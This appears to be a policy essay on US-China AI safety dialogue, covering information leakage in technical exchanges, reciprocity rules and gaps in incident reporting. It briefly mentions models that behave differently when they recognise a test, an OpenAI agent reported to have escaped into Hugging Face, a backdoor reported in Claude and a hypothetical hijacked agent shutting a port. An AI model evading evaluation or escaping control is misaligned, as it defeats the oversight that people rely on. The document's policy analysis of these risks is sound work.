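Kimmel describes, without naming anyone, a "vocal camp" in Washington that thinks China has every reason to concede little in direct talks. Long negotiations can delay changes that Beijing doesn't want. The two governments may also use the same words to mean different things. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he could mean protecting users or protecting China's technology from foreign threats.

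Critics of Beijing also cite its record on earlier promises. In 2015, the two governments agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable. It covered only theft meant to help companies, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

The sceptics have a stronger case against sharing knowledge of testing methods than against many other concessions, because a state cannot take back knowledge it has shared. If talks collapse, the United States can stop approving chip sales, but a Chinese laboratory that has learned an elicitation technique will keep using it.

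The named analysts who come closest to this position mostly object to ambitious agreements. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants tighter export controls but thinks they are compatible with safety cooperation. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he would seek agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. VOA reports that he also said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship can bear. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings Institution event that arms control was the wrong framework because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred to discuss standards and guidelines, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Neither man's objection rules out a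 limited exchange about testing.

Kimmel accepts many of the sceptics' complaints but thinks cooperation on a range of subjects would still protect both countries. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. Thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, are too few to represent expert opinion. Still, repairs to open-source software are public, so the two countries could share them without explaining how their models had found the flaws.

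Supporters of the talks also expect to learn something about China. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that Americans learn through talks where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. Without talks, she argued, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade American sceptics, but it would also give Chinese officials who read it good reason to say less at the next meeting.

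### What a question gives away

People at a technical meeting disclose things by asking questions as well as by answering them. At the Brookings event, Sheehan suggested that the two countries discuss how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a Chinese engineer asks how American testers prevent this in an agent that remembers its earlier sessions. Even before the Americans answer, her question suggests to them that her laboratory has such an agent or plans to build one, that the problem worries her, and that she doesn't have a good solution.

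An analyst can estimate how much the question reveals. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her laboratory has not solved the problem. He expects a laboratory without a solution to ask about it 60 per cent of the time, and one with a solution to ask 10 per cent of the time, perhaps to compare methods. After hearing the question, he should put the chance that the laboratory has no solution at

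(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86 per cent

If she doesn't ask, the chance falls to about 31 per cent by the same reasoning. These numbers are invented, and a real analyst would be less sure of them.

The engineer could disguise her interest by also asking about problems her laboratory has solved. If she was equally likely to ask about a problem whether or not her laboratory had solved it, her questions wouldn't reveal which solutions it had, but the meeting would fill up with questions nobody needed answered. The two sides could instead agree in advance on a written list of questions and both answer all of them. Negotiating the list would still reveal some of their priorities.

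Refusing to answer can also reveal information. If an American official declines to discuss payment agents only when she knows of an attack on them, her refusal confirms that the attack exists. To avoid this, she would need to refuse all such questions, even when she knows of no attack.

The less experienced side will probably ask more questions, so it may learn more about testing but also reveal more about itself to its rival. Chu's argument is therefore plausible, but it depends on who attends. The political officials China sent to Geneva in 2024 were unlikely to ask revealing technical questions.

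### Equal rules for unequal sides

If American testers know more than Chinese testers, the United States can lose more than China under the same rule. Suppose the Americans know 100 useful facts about how models fail and the Chinese know 60, including 50 that the Americans also know.

| Rule | New facts China learns | New facts the United States learns |
|---|---|---|
| Each side shares everything | 50 | 10 |
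| One new fact for each new fact | 10 | 10 |
| Each side shares a tenth of its facts, chosen at random | about 5 | about 1 |

The second rule looks fairest, but it would leave China without 40 facts that might make its models safer. It would also be hard to apply, since neither side can tell which of its facts are new to the other without describing them.

Nobody has measured the gap in testing skill between the two sides. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that top Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, China Daily reports. Those scores measure the models, not the skill of the people who test them. A narrower gap would make exchanges more equal, but it could also make Washington less willing to talk. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom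 to approve the discussions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Counting facts also leaves out the benefit to the United States when a Chinese developer repairs a model that Americans use. Sheehan therefore proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which neither country makes its safety measures conditional on a concession from the other. An American official would report a fault to a Chinese developer if the repair was worth the risk to the United States, even if China had nothing to report in return.

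But Guo and Cai both insist on reciprocity, so Chinese officials may be uncomfortable with a process that doesn't track what each side shares. The two approaches can be combined if reciprocity applies to the procedure. Both countries would withhold the same categories of information, review disclosures in the same way and answer within the same time, but they wouldn't have to share equal amounts.

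China can also contribute information other than attack tactics. It already requires developers to register many public AI services, and it has more experience than the United States with compulsory incident reporting. American officials can read the Chinese rules themselves, but they would need Chinese regulators to tell them what the rules don't show, such as which incidents companies fail to report and what the state does with the reports it gets.

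China also has relevant experience with open-weight models. Z.ai and Concordia AI are developing a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red groups before release. A developer could publish a green model in full but would have to suspend the release of a red one pending review. It might release a yellow model in stages, give access only to approved researchers, or run it only on its own servers while testing continued. Xiao writes that an open model from Z.ai also helped contain the OpenAI agent that escaped into Hugging Face.

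Chan suggested at Brookings that the governments start with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. This would avoid a long argument over what each side must disclose. Engineers would learn little from public information, but officials would find out whether their counterparts came prepared.

### Finding out what the other side withheld

Neither government could reliably tell whether the other had withheld something vital. If American testers found a serious fault in a Chinese open-weight model, they wouldn't know whether the developer was already aware of it. Internal records might show this, but no company is likely to hand those to a rival state. Even if an intelligence agency obtained them secretly, its government couldn't use them in an accusation without exposing the source.

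One side could later discover that the other had withheld an attack tactic. Suppose criminals hijack an agent built on a Chinese model and shut down a port in Shanghai. A leaked document then shows that an American agency had known about the attack method for eight months. The agency may have been waiting for American companies to fix their own models, but the Chinese government could see its silence as a decision to leave China exposed, or even as preparation for an American attack. The two governments would then argue about intent, as they did over the 2015 agreement.

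They could reduce this danger by stating in advance what each may withhold. The American agency's silence would then be within the rules, though people in Shanghai would probably dislike it just as much. The agency could also have sent a short notice to warn of an attack, not yet fixed, on agents that control industrial equipment, and to recommend that a person approve the agents' actions. Like the entries on Project Zero's public list, the notice would have to leave out the details.

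*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, says China and the United States must settle which incidents they report, how quickly, and what information they share. It also calls for constraints on a side that fails to report, but it doesn't specify them, and no court could impose them. The injured side could stop sharing information, but it would then lose warnings just after learning how much it needed them.

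A joint inquiry would be less destructive. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes consultation and review after an incident, alongside routine sharing and notification procedures. Written records of the exchanges would help that review, but they wouldn't show everything each government knew.

A review also comes too late to calm a crisis. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an incident involving its AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The two governments may not even be able to reach each other. Kimmel writes that during the 2023 balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

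### What companies do not report

A government can't share, or choose to withhold, a finding that its companies never report. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, Lee and Hedlin argue that this is a more urgent problem than whether either government is willing to use the incident channel.

No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix security problems, but not to report them to a regulator. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents, but it cannot enforce them itself. The government also cannot easily find the faults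 on its own. Lee and Hedlin put CAISSI's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

China has more power over its companies, and its two-day rule already requires them to report many software flaws. But Lee and Hedlin note that China divides responsibility for AI among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its records. Xiao sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have the knowledge but government has the power.

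This gap could matter more than the limits on sharing. If companies reported 30 per cent of serious faults to their government and the government passed on half of those, the other country would hear about 15 per cent. The government could raise that to 30 per cent either by withholding nothing or by persuading companies to report twice as many faults while still withholding half.

The limits can also affect how much companies report. An American developer that feared its government might pass an unrepaired fault to a Chinese competitor would have a reason not to report it. A Chinese developer might worry that Washington would use an admitted fault to justify a ban or sanctions. These fears have some basis on both sides. Xiao recounts that a Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

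Governments could encourage companies to report what they find by promising not to pass it on until the flaw is fixed, unless criminals are already using the attack. They could also remove the company's name where possible. They would have more trouble promising not to use a safety report from a rival state's company against it in a trade dispute, because the officials who impose sanctions don't always explain what evidence they relied on.
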